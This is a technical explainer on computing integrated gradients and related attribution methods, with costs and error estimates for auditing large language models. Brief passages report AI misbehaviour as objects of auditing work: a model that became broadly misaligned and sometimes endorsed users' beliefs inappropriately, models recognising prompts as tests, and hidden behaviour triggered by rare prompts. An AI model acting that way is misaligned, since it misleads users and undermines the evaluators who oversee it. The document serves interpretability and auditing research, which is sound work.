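Arora and colleagues included expected gradients among the baselines for their learned scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They scored whole components on 100 to 1,000 pairs of prompts per task. The table gives averages on the benchmark's validation set, and higher is better for both measures:

| Method | Gradients per pair | CPR | Compactness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
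| Attribution patching | 1 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| IG, 5 steps | 5 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| IG, 10 steps | 10 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| IG, 30 steps | 30 | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Expected gradients | 1 | 1.31 | 0.46 |

One random gradient per pair did as well as 30 fixed ones. It also did much better than attribution patching, which takes the same number of gradients but always computes them on the clean prompt. The difference was clearest for Qwen2.5 on the task with two names. Attribution patching and five-step IG both had a CPR of 0.25, about what a random order gets, while expected gradients had 1.36 and 30-step IG had 1.35. More examples probably would not have fixed five-step IG's low score, because it used the same positions along the path for every example.

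When the same methods scored edges, five-step IG was nearly as good as the others, with a CPR of 1.56 against 1.59 for expected gradients and 1.61 for 10-step IG. The random points saved computation there but didn't improve the circuits.

These scores evaluate circuits, so they don't measure the distance from the exact integral. On the two-name task with Llama, expected gradients had a CPR of 1.80 and 30-step IG had 1.52, although expected gradients only gives a noisy estimate of what 30-step IG computes. CPR can evidently rise for reasons other than accuracy. The expected-gradients scores also come from a single random seed, and a few repeats would have shown how much they vary.

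### What a repeated sample can show

*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) shares IG's computation across inputs in a different way. It is a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a language model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given token. The benchmark measures how many connections between the features of two layers the model needs.

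Two layers with 512 features each have 262,144 possible connections between them. To rank these, Fillingham and colleagues drew activations from 576 points in the training data. At each point, they attributed every later feature to the earlier ones, using IG with a zero baseline and a five-term sum. They then took the root mean square of the 576 attributions for each connection. Every later feature is a separate output, so this can take up to 576 × 5 × 512 gradients, or about 1.5 million. Their main model has only 216,000 parameters, and one set of attributions for its four layers took at most 20 minutes on one GPU.

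A second random sample gave "virtually identical scores", which is good evidence that 576 points are enough to make the sampling noise small. The agreement doesn't show that five terms are enough for the integral, because both runs used the same five-term rule and would share its bias, just as two samples of the cubic example would both give 2.406.

The root mean square also changes which sampling plan is best. Squaring makes every error positive, so noise adds to the score instead of cancelling. If a is the exact attribution for an example and w is the variance of one random draw, the squared draw has an expected value of a² + w. The two features of the cubic example show the effect when each of many copies gets one random point:

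| | Exact attribution | Root mean square of the draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 2 | 2.19 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.89 |

The second feature looks almost half as important as the first, although its attribution is 0. More examples don't help, because the score converges to a value that includes the noise. Using several points per example is therefore sensible for this kind of score. Another solution is to draw two independent points for each example and multiply their estimates instead of squaring one. The errors are then independent, so the expected value of the product is a².

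Averages of absolute values have the same problem. This matters when developers penalize attributions during training. Erion and colleagues report that a single draw per example is enough, because the draws average out over many training steps. They use other inputs in the same batch as baselines, so the only extra work is one gradient per step. But their penalties depend on absolute values, such as the absolute difference between the attributions of neighbouring pixels, and noise makes these differences look larger than they are. This may be one reason Hesse and colleagues needed about 32 draws in their training experiment to match a single exact gradient.

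### Training a network to predict attributions

Averaging doesn't help someone who needs a separate attribution for each of a million inputs, but a learned explainer might. This is a second network that predicts an input's attributions in one forward pass. It is trained only once, so the computation used for training is spread across all later explanations.

Most learned explainers predict Shapley values, which need far more computation than IG. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) trains an explainer without computing the true values. It relies on the classical result that Shapley values are the numbers whose sums best match the model's output on subsets of the features, under a particular weighting of the subsets. Training can therefore remove random features, run the original model on the rest, and adjust the explainer so that the sum of its attributions for the remaining features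 better matches that output. On tables and images, the trained explainer was orders of magnitude faster than methods that start afresh for each input.

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, use a simpler recipe. They compute a quick, noisy estimate of the attributions for each training input and train the explainer to predict it. This works because a network that minimises squared error learns the average of its noisy labels. If a(x) is the exact attribution, ã(x) the noisy label and â(x) the prediction, then for labels that are right on average

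$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat a(x) - \tilde a(x)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat a(x) - a(x)\|^2 + \text{label noise}$$

The last term doesn't depend on the explainer, so training on noisy labels has the same optimum as training on exact ones. Noise slows training, but biased labels are worse because the explainer learns the wrong function however long it trains.

*Stochastic Amortization* estimates Shapley values, two related kinds of attribution (Banzhaf values and LIME), and the value of individual training examples for a model's accuracy. It does not cover IG, but its argument applies directly. One draw of expected gradients would be a suitable label because it is right on average and takes only one gradient. A five-step sum takes five times as many gradients but would be a worse label, because the explainer would learn its bias.

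### When a learned explainer pays off

If training takes T gradients' worth of computation, a direct explanation takes C and a prediction takes c, the explainer saves computation once the number of inputs exceeds

$$\frac{T}{C - c}$$

As a rough estimate, suppose the explainer is as large as the model and trains for 20 rounds on 10,000 inputs. The labels take 10,000 gradients and the training takes about 200,000, for a total of about 210,000. The explainer therefore starts to save computation after about 700 inputs compared with 300-step IG, or about 4,200 compared with 50-step IG. Covert and colleagues found a threshold of the same order for valuing training examples. Their method was more efficient than separate calculations for datasets of more than about 1,000 points, and they often measured a tenfold speedup.

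The threshold applies to one model, one choice of output and one kind of baseline. A new version of the model may need a new explainer, so a developer who tests a checkpoint every week could have to train an explainer every week. There is also no reason to train an explainer to find a dataset average, because averaging the 10,000 noisy labels already gives it.

The larger risk is an input unlike the training data. An explainer predicts attributions from patterns in earlier inputs and doesn't compute the model's gradients on the new one. Suppose a model returns

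$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 10)$$

and x₂ was below 10 in all the training inputs. With a zero baseline, every label for x₂ was 0, so the explainer has no reason to predict anything else. At x₂ = 12, the second term adds 2 to the output, and IG attributes this correctly to x₂. An explainer that still predicts 0 has missed the only unusual thing about the input.

The completeness gap would reveal this error, since the predicted attributions sum to 2 less than the change in output. But an explainer that rescales its predictions to match that change would pass this check on every input. Covert and colleagues report that their explainers work well on examples outside the training set, which is encouraging for ordinary inputs. A rare prompt that triggers hidden behaviour is a much harder test, so calculating the attributions directly is safer there.

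Arora and colleagues propose an explainer of this kind for the internal components of language models as future work. They suggest training a network to predict separate scores for each prompt, task or model checkpoint, whereas Matryoshka attribution learns one set of scores for a whole dataset. The network could learn directly from a circuit objective, without IG labels.

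## Is the exact integral the right target?

So far, the distance from exact IG has counted as error. But an attribution can match the integral to ten decimal places and still explain a model badly, because the integral depends on a baseline and a path that the user chooses. A function of two features shows how much the choice matters:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 (1 + x_2)$$

From the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 2, and the exact attributions are 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. From the baseline (0, 1), the output also rises from 0 to 2, but x₂ doesn't change, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 0. Both sets of attributions are exact, so using more steps can't help anyone choose between them.

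The path raises a similar problem because its intermediate points are unlike the training data, and training doesn't constrain the gradients there. Miglani and colleagues found large gradients even where the output is flat along the path. According to *Guided Integrated Gradients*, these gradients point mostly away from the path, towards nearby images with very different predictions. They tend to point in similar directions from one step to the next, so they don't average out, and even an accurate integral gives irrelevant pixels sizeable attributions.

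The best argument for exact IG is that it at least gives researchers a fixed target. Two teams that use the same model, baseline and path should get the same numbers, so any disagreement comes from a bug or numerical error. A poor baseline is easy to replace, but comparing two baselines requires a numerical error smaller than the difference between their attributions. The 24% to 45% errors that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured could easily hide such a difference. This is a good reason to compute the integral accurately, but it doesn't show that the integral is the right measure of what someone wants to know about the model.

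### How much the baseline matters

*Guided Integrated Gradients* compares several baselines and paths by how well their attributions match human-drawn outlines of the relevant part of each image. A score of 1 means every pixel inside the outline ranks above every pixel outside it, and a random ranking scores 0.5.

| Method | ImageNet photographs | Open Images photographs | Retina scans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
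| IG, black baseline | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| IG, average over black and white | 0.667 | 0.572 | 0.824 |
| IG, average over two random baselines | 0.689 | 0.600 | 0.791 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG, black baseline | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG with 20 anchors, black baseline | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |

Random baselines improved IG on photographs and made it worse on retina scans, so no single baseline is best for all images.

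The last row shows how little this test reveals about the model. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, beats IG with a black baseline on Open Images. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate explanation would highlight the water and score badly.

Some text models have a more natural baseline than zeros. Diffusion language models generate text by filling in masked positions, so they learn an embedding that stands for a missing word. They are trained to make predictions from a fully masked sentence, but not from a row of zeros. Using the mask embedding improves only the baseline, however, and not the points between it and the input. Most chat models predict text from left to right and have no such mask token.

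### What the alternatives compute

Several methods change the path, the baseline or the way each step divides the credit. With unlimited steps, they give the following attributions for x₁(1 + x₂), starting from (0, 0) where the method lets the user choose:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact IG | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Guided IG | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2 |
| IG² | 1.82 | 0.18 | 2 |
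| IDGI on the straight line | 1.77 | 0.23 | 2 |
| Path-sampled IG, uniform | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1.17 |

These methods differ from IG because they compute different quantities, not because of numerical error. When one of them beats IG in a test, a different quantity has scored better. RiemannOpt, by contrast, changes where the steps are placed but still approximates the same integral as IG.

### Guided IG

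Guided IG moves the features with the smallest absolute gradients first. The published version moves 10% of the features at a time. In the example, the gradient at (0, 0) is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so x₂ moves first. Moving x₂ has no effect while x₁ is 0, so its attribution is 0. Then x₁ moves, with a gradient of 2, and the whole output is attributed to it.

The attributions still satisfy completeness. Although the steps for one image have to run one after another, software can process several images in parallel.

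Guided IG can also return to the straight line at fixed points, called anchors, and adding more of them brings its path closer to IG's. Going from no anchors to 40 lowered the ImageNet score from 0.712 to 0.690 but raised the retina score from 0.619 to 0.865. Because moving closer to IG changed the two scores in opposite directions, the score can't be a measure of how accurately a method approximates IG.

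Another test in the paper penalises IG even when the integration is perfect, although it looks more like a test of accuracy. It follows a closed loop from an image through two random points and back, and treats any nonzero attribution as an error. Guided IG's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller than IG's. But zero is the correct answer only under the paper's own definition, which averages over all possible paths. Completeness requires the attributions around a loop to sum to zero, but not each one to be zero. For example, for x₁(1 + x₂), going from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1) and straight back to (0, 0) gives exact attributions of −0.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

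### Blur IG

With Blur IG, the user doesn't have to choose a baseline colour, but the blurred image at the start of the path still acts as a baseline. The method computes about as many gradients as IG for the same number of steps and works only on images or similar signals.

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, compared Blur IG with IG on 11 image classifiers, and each method did better on the test whose starting image resembled its own baseline. IG scored higher on all 11 in an insertion test that starts from a black image, while Blur IG scored higher on all 11 in a related test that starts from a blurred image and restores its most important pixels.

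That may not be the whole explanation. The second test plots accuracy against the amount of information in the partly restored image, measured by compressed file size. When Yang and colleagues measured it by visual similarity to the original instead, IG was ahead on seven classifiers and Blur IG on three, with one tie. The images and attributions were the same, so which method looked better depended on the design of the test.

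### IG²

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, replace both the path and the baseline:

1. Choose a reference, which is an example from another class, such as a gorilla if the photograph shows a Doberman.
2. Change the photograph in small steps so that the network's internal representation of it becomes more like that of the reference.
3. Use the end of this search as the baseline, and the trajectory as the path.
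4. Integrate the gradients of the Doberman output along the path.
5. Repeat with other references and average the results.

The baseline that the search finds usually differs from the reference. If the reference in the example is (0, 0) and the representation is the output, the search follows the gradient from (1, 1) and stops at (0, 0.73), where the output is already 0. Less of the output is then attributed to x₂, because it changes only from 0.73 to 1.

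The search takes as many gradients as the integration, and the method commonly averages over about 10 references, so it takes about 20 times as many gradients as IG. With the 500 steps that Zhuo and Ge used for ImageNet, that is about 10,000 gradients per photograph. Batching the references reduces the running time to 10 to 20 times that of IG.

Zhuo and Ge also tested the path and baseline separately, on images of defects on semiconductor wafers:

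| Path | Baseline | Match with expert outlines | Insertion score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | Black | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Straight | Defect-free wafers from the dataset | 0.810 | 0.777 |
| Straight | From the IG² search | 0.845 | 0.842 |
| IG² | From the IG² search | 0.849 | 0.898 |

The baseline accounted for almost all of the improvement in the match with the outlines, while the path accounted for most of the improvement in the insertion score. The dataset baseline improved one score and lowered the other. On a small classifier for questions, the full method used 20 times as many gradients as IG from zero embeddings but raised the insertion score only from 0.937 to 0.942.

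IG² explains why the network prefers this class to another, so its higher scores don't make it a better approximation of IG. The result depends on the other class, so the user still has to make a choice, now about the reference. References from closely related classes improved the match with the outlines from 0.864 to 0.905 on photographs with distracting objects, but reduced it from 0.781 to 0.755 on plain backgrounds.

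### IDGI

IDGI, short for important direction gradient integration, keeps whatever path it is given and divides up each step differently. If gᵢ is the gradient for feature i at the start of the step, the feature receives

$$\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2} \times \text{change in output over the step}$$

Ordinary IG multiplies each gradient by the distance the feature moved. Yang and colleagues split this movement into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. To a first approximation, the second part doesn't change the output, so they treat its contribution as noise.

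IDGI takes about as much computation as IG, because it needs the output at both ends of each step and IG's forward passes already supply most of these outputs. Its attributions add up exactly to the change in output even with very few steps, so checking the completeness gap can't detect numerical errors. Unlike IG, IDGI isn't linear, so the attributions for a sum of two models are generally not the sum of their attributions.

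More seriously, squaring the gradient removes its sign. In the loan example, where the approval score falls with age, the exact IG attributions are −11.33 for age and 13.33 for income. The IDGI attributions are 1.49 for age and 0.51 for income. Both pairs add up to the score's rise of 2, but IDGI's result makes it look as if getting older helped the applicant. Whenever the output rises along the whole path, IDGI can't give any feature a negative attribution.

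Yang and colleagues applied IDGI to the paths of IG, Guided IG and Blur IG. IDGI improved the insertion score in all 33 combinations of path and classifier, for example from 0.348 to 0.478 for IG on InceptionV3. They say they aren't trying to reduce numerical error, so these gains come from dividing credit differently. Insertion tests use only the ranking of pixels, and ignoring signs and distances may well improve that ranking. But ignoring them would be harmful in a report to a loan applicant.

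### Path-sampled IG

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, from April 2026, starts from the idea of averaging IG over many baselines, but takes all of them from the straight line between the original baseline and the input. A gradient at position α counts only for the baselines that lie before it. If the baselines are spread uniformly, the average is therefore a single integral with the weight α:

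$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \alpha\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

This takes no more gradients than IG. Like other weightings, it violates completeness, because the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the average output along the path. In the example, that sum is 2 − 0.83 = 1.17.

The paper proves that if the gradients contain independent random noise, the weighting reduces the variance of an attribution to a third. A simulation with three functions of three variables is consistent with this, but the paper includes no test on a trained network. The weighting also shrinks the attributions, which makes the reduction in variance less useful. For a linear function, one of the three in the simulation, each attribution falls to 50% of its unweighted value, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58%. The noise grows by about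 15% relative to the attribution.

The weighting also brings back some of the saturation problem that IG was meant to solve, because it gives the most weight to gradients near the input, where a saturated output has levelled off. For the sigmoid that rises around 0.2, the only feature gets an attribution of 0.20 instead of 0.98. Lower variance in this method is not evidence that its attributions are closer to exact IG.

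### Evidence from language models

For language models, the most important comparison is between IG and a single gradient. *Jacobian Scopes* compares them on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and on two tasks, predicting the last word of a story passage and predicting the last word of a translation. For each of 1,000 texts per task, it removes the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measures how much the log-probability of the correct word drops. IG uses 20 steps from zero embeddings.

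The researchers removed tokens by replacing their embeddings with zeros, and then repeated the test with padding tokens, which models use to fill unused positions. The results for translation were as follows, where a larger drop means that the method found more important tokens:

| Model | IG, zeros | Gradient × Input, zeros | IG, padding | Gradient × Input, padding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
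| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.27 | 1.46 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.36 | 1.35 | 2.08 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.87 | 1.36 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.34 | 1.17 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

When the test used zeros as the replacement, IG was clearly better than the single gradient in one of 12 comparisons across both tasks, about equal in five and worse in six. That advantage, on Gemma-3 4B, disappeared when the test used padding tokens instead. IG's path also starts from zeros, so the advantage may have depended on the baseline matching the test's replacement.

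The paper suggests that IG's weak results are partly due to attention sinks, which are tokens, usually at the start of a text, that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Near the zero baseline, they can distort the gradients and may give early tokens too much credit. Numerical error is another possible cause. Most of the change in a normalisation layer's output can happen very close to zero, before the first of the 20 steps, which is 5% of the way along the path. The scores are therefore evidence against 20-step IG from zero embeddings, but they can't show whether exact IG would do better.

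The paper's own methods, the Jacobian Scopes, take one backward pass and measure how sensitive the prediction is to each token:

- Semantic Scope uses the length of the gradient of one word's logit.
- Temperature Scope measures the effect on the length of the final hidden state, which controls how sharply the probabilities concentrate on a few words.
- Fisher Scope finds the direction in which a small change to the final hidden state would alter the probabilities most, and measures how strongly each token can move the state in that direction.

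With zeros as the replacement, the best of the three methods significantly beat the better of IG and Gradient × Input in 10 of 12 comparisons. The three methods' scores have no baseline, sign or fixed sum. They can identify influential tokens but can't show that a word supplied, say, 40% of an output.

Long chains of reasoning are another case where a ranking may be enough. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentences that five reasoning models need to solve mathematics problems. For each sentence, they ran one backward pass from its token probabilities and measured the gradient at every earlier sentence. They used the resulting scores to discard sentences with little influence, then tried removing the others one by one, starting with the least influential. They kept each of these removals only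 if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and still assigned the shortened chain a fairly high probability.

The resulting core contained 18% to 31% of the sentences that led up to the answer. Removing sentences in random order left 22% to 33%. The gradient ranking produced a smaller core in nine of ten combinations of model and dataset, by 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points, and a larger one for OLMo-3 on one dataset. Most of the shortening therefore came from the removal tests. IG with five steps would need five times as many backward passes for a ranking that the removal tests check anyway, which leaves limited room for a more accurate integral to improve the result.

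### The impossibility theorem

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues published a result in 2024 that applies even to a perfectly computed integral. It concerns people who use attributions to infer how a model behaves near an input, for instance whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. The theorem assumes that:

- the attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity, as IG and Shapley values do
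- the possible models include piecewise-linear functions with enough pieces, as ordinary neural networks do
- the person draws the conclusion from the attributions alone

Under these assumptions, there are models for which no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

Two functions of one feature show why. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, take

$$A(x) = \frac{x}{2}, \qquad B(x) = x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1.5)$$

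Both outputs rise from 0 to 1, so completeness gives x an attribution of 1 in both. But at x = 2, A is rising with a slope of 0.5 and B is falling with a slope of −1. Someone who sees only the attribution has to give the same answer for both models about whether the output is rising or falling, so they will be wrong about one of them. Answering at random doesn't help, because any random rule is wrong about B as often as it is right about A, and so can't be right more than half the time about both. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up many such functions, because each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

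More steps can't help, because the attributions in this example are already exact. Giving up linearity isn't enough either, since IDGI and Guided IG do so and still give x an attribution of 1 in both models. This is because they satisfy completeness and there is only one feature.

The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that trained networks usually behave like this pair. Attributions might predict local behaviour well on a particular kind of model, but someone would have to test that. The theorem also doesn't contradict what IG is meant to measure, since x accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 1 in both models.

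It also doesn't apply to other ways of studying local behaviour. A single gradient at x = 2 distinguishes the two models, and so does running each at 2 and 2.1. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what to learn about the model, because evaluating it repeatedly can then answer that question better than a more complicated attribution method.

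## How should an audit of a large model choose its method and number of steps?

An auditor may want to know which parts of a prompt led to an answer, whether a protected attribute such as sex affected a decision, or which internal components to inspect. On the first question, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) used 50-step IG to find the words that lead two small language models to classify a prompt as a test.

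Some questions don't need attributions. To find out whether changing "he" to "she" changes a credit decision, an auditor can run the model on both versions, which takes two forward passes. IG with 50 steps takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes and answers the question less directly.

Swapping the words that state a person's sex can miss bias if the model also infers sex from a name or a hobby. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) therefore changes the model's internal representation of the attribute instead of the words. In simulated court, credit, college-admission and medical decisions, this revealed bias that a simpler test on the prompts had missed. A different way of altering the prompts confirmed the bias. The method requires access to activations but not to gradients.

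### How much error is acceptable

Suppose the output changes by 1.00 between the baseline and the input, and every computed attribution is within 0.05 of the exact one. Three tokens have computed attributions of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.01.

- The first token certainly ranks above the second, because the difference of 0.18 is more than twice the possible error.
- The first token's share of the change is between 25% and 35%, so a report that says "30%" should also give the range.
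- The third token's exact attribution could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.06. If the auditor counts a token as irrelevant only when its attribution is below 0.02 in size, this result doesn't settle the matter.

To call the third token irrelevant, the auditor would have to reduce the possible error from 0.05 to below 0.01. If the integration rule's error is inversely proportional to the number of steps, that takes more than five times as many steps. Auditors rarely have a guaranteed limit on the error, so they have to estimate it, for instance by doubling the number of steps and checking how much the attributions change.

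Even an exact attribution of 0 doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. For the function from the first section that returns the smaller of two features, IG gives the second feature an attribution of 0 at the input (1, 3). But setting the second feature to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. An auditor should change a feature and run the model again before claiming that it had no effect.

To measure how far rankings and values can diverge, Achara and colleagues attributed a language model's uncertainty score, which lies between 0 and 1, for four synthetic medical questions and compared runs with different numbers of samples. With other questions as baselines, the median rank correlation between runs was 0.995. But the median completeness gap was 0.065, above their limit of 0.01, and the attribution vectors differed by 16% of their length, above the limit of 10%. With a zero baseline, the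 rank correlation was still 0.984, although the gap was 0.64. These runs would have been enough for an auditor who needed only a stable order, but reporting shares would have required a more accurate calculation.

### Computation for a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose an audit covers 100,000 prompts of 2,000 tokens each. The model has 70 billion parameters and is dense, meaning it uses all of them for every token.

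A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter and token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about two more to compute gradients with respect to activations. (Training needs another two for the gradients of the weights, which attribution doesn't use.) One gradient therefore takes about

$$4 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 2{,}000 = 5.6 \times 10^{14} \text{ operations}$$

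Assuming a chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, this takes 1.4 seconds. The actual speed depends on the chip and the software.

| Steps | Time per prompt on one chip | Chip-hours for 100,000 prompts | Time on 64 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4 seconds | 39 | 36 minutes |
| 5 | 7 seconds | 194 | 3 hours |
| 50 | 70 seconds | 1,940 | 30 hours |
| 300 | 7 minutes | 11,700 | 7.6 days |

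The computation in the last row could take too long for an outside audit, even if the auditor can afford the chips. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The estimate leaves out several things:

- Attention compares tokens with each other, so its computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. In a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, this adds about 3% to 6% at 2,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, it takes 1.4 to 2.8 times as many operations as everything else.
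- The weights alone take up 140 GB at two bytes each, so the model usually has to be spread over several chips, and communication between them reduces the useful speed.
- If the intermediate values for the backward pass don't fit in memory, the software can recompute most of them, but this takes roughly another forward pass and raises every figure in the table by about half.
- The table assumes one baseline and one output number per prompt. For an answer of 200 tokens, the auditor can explain the log-probability of the whole answer as one number. Separate explanations for each token would take about 100 times as much computation.

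Checking the error also takes computation. A reference run with 1,000 steps on 200 of the prompts takes 78 chip-hours, twice as many as the whole one-step job.

Removing parts of the prompt directly takes less computation than IG when there are few parts to test. A forward pass takes half as many operations as a gradient, so 50-step IG takes as much computation as 100 direct tests. If the auditor divides a 2,000-token prompt into 40 passages of 50 tokens, removing each in turn takes 40 forward passes, or the equivalent of 20 gradients. Removal also measures an actual change in the model's output, though it can miss two passages that contain the same information, because the model can still use one when the other is gone. Removing each of the 2,000 tokens separately would take the equivalent of 1,000 gradients, so IG is more practical at that level of detail.

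### Screen first, then test

When there are too many candidates to test, an auditor can score them all with a few gradients, then intervene directly on the highest-scoring ones. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes this as the usual role of gradients. The interventions are necessary because a gradient score can be far from the true effect, as in attribution patching.

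OpenAI has used this procedure to investigate unwanted behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They typically use a sparse autoencoder with 2 million features, far too many to test one at a time. They scored feature i at token t by

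$$\delta_{i,t} = -\,(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

where a is the model's activation, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the feature's direction and g is the gradient of the loss on the model's answer. This is Gradient × Input with the average activation as the baseline. A positive score means that resetting the feature to its average should make the answer less likely. One backward pass gives the gradient, and each feature then needs only two dot products per token.

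Dupre la Tour and Mossing computed these scores for 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable answers to the same prompts, and kept the 100 features whose scores differed most between the two kinds of answer. They then strengthened or suppressed each feature while the model wrote new answers, which GPT-5 graded. This set contained more features that could change the behaviour than a set of 100 chosen by how much their activations differed between the misaligned model and a normal one.

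They repeated the procedure with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. The same feature, associated with provocative language, ranked first in both studies. Strengthening it increased misaligned answers by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%.

The interventions are good evidence about the features that passed the screen, but they can't reveal a feature that the screen missed because of saturation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge this problem and name IG as a possible refinement. They also steered with random features to show the typical range of effects, but didn't estimate how many influential features fell outside the top 100.

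An auditor can estimate this by testing a random sample of the candidates that the screen rejected:

1. Decide in advance what counts as important, such as a change of at least 5% in the chosen metric when patching the component.
2. Score all candidates with the gradient method.
3. Patch the highest-scoring candidates.
4. Patch a random sample of the rest in the same way.
5. Multiply the share of important components in the random sample by the number of rejected candidates.

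Suppose there are 100,000 components. The auditor patches the top 2,000 and finds that 600 are important. Of 1,000 components drawn at random from the other 98,000, five are important. The estimated number of misses is

$$98{,}000 \times \frac{5}{1{,}000} = 490$$

so the screen found about 600 of 1,090 important components, or 55%. Five successes in 1,000 is a small number to extrapolate from. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 160 to 1,140 misses, which means that the screen found somewhere between 34% and 79%. Even if the random sample had contained no important components, there could still be about 290 among the rejected ones (the upper 95% limit). Lowering that limit to 30 would take a random sample of almost 10,000.

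Suppose that each test uses 100 prompts of 2,000 tokens on the 70-billion-parameter model. Testing one component takes 70 seconds on one chip, so testing all 100,000 would take 1,940 chip-hours, while the 3,000 tests in the example take 58 chip-hours. The screen itself takes under three minutes with one gradient per prompt and 23 minutes with ten. Using fewer steps in the screen would save little, since nearly all the computation goes into the tests. It is better to use ten steps or, if only the average scores matter, to draw one random point per prompt and add more prompts.

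The trade-off is different if the auditor needs a separate explanation for each of the 100,000 prompts. One gradient per prompt takes 39 chip-hours, and running 50 steps on 2,000 high-scoring prompts and 1,000 random ones adds 58. The total of 97 chip-hours is 5% of what 50 steps on every prompt would take. The random prompts are needed here too, because saturation can lower the one-gradient scores of the very prompts that need 50 steps.

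### Two published procedures from 2026

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, used IG to find neurons responsible for demographic bias in three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They scored only the inputs to the last layer, which converts the final hidden state to logits, so extra steps take little computation. But the scores can't show where in the earlier layers the bias arose.

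They then fixed the activations of the highest-scoring neurons at a constant value. On a test of gender stereotypes, Llama 3.1 originally chose the stereotyped answer 25 percentage points more often than the opposite one. The intervention reduced this difference to 5 points with one version of the scores and to 1 point with another. On a second benchmark, they compared neurons selected by one version of the scores with 50 random selections, and the neurons selected by score reduced bias more. This comparison supports the ranking, but it doesn't show how many important neurons the selection missed.

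Achara and colleagues used a similar screening idea when they used 2,048 points for only five of their 128 baselines and 512 for the rest. This took only 12% more points in total than using 512 for every baseline.

Their main study shows that the number of samples needed also depends on what the results have to support. For Llama-2-7B, 1,024 samples were not enough to pass their checks that the ranking was stable, so they averaged three such runs. They then set the highest-ranked token's embedding to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing each of 20 randomly drawn tokens. Over 100 questions, zeroing the top token changed the uncertainty score by 0.045 more than zeroing a random one did, with a 95% interval from 0.030 to 0.062. This supports the ranking on average, but it doesn't test the accuracy of the other tokens' scores.

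### What access auditors have

Anyone can compute gradients for a model with public weights. For a closed model, outside auditors depend on the developer. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor can use |
| --- | --- |
| Black-box | prompts and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning |
| Grey-box | also some internal information, such as embeddings, activations or log-probabilities |
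| White-box | full access, including gradients and fine-tuning |

Outside evaluators often had only black-box access, according to findings from January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the same month, calls access to model internals "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Its examples of deeper access include tests by the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security, and pilot projects with the non-profits METR and Apollo Research.

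According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), adequate access for in-house evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes activations, gradients and logits, as appropriate. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get access equivalent to whatever the developer's own evaluations relied on. Its proposed minimum for outsiders includes activations and fine-tuning but doesn't mention gradients, so an auditor who needs integrated gradients might have to request gradient access separately.

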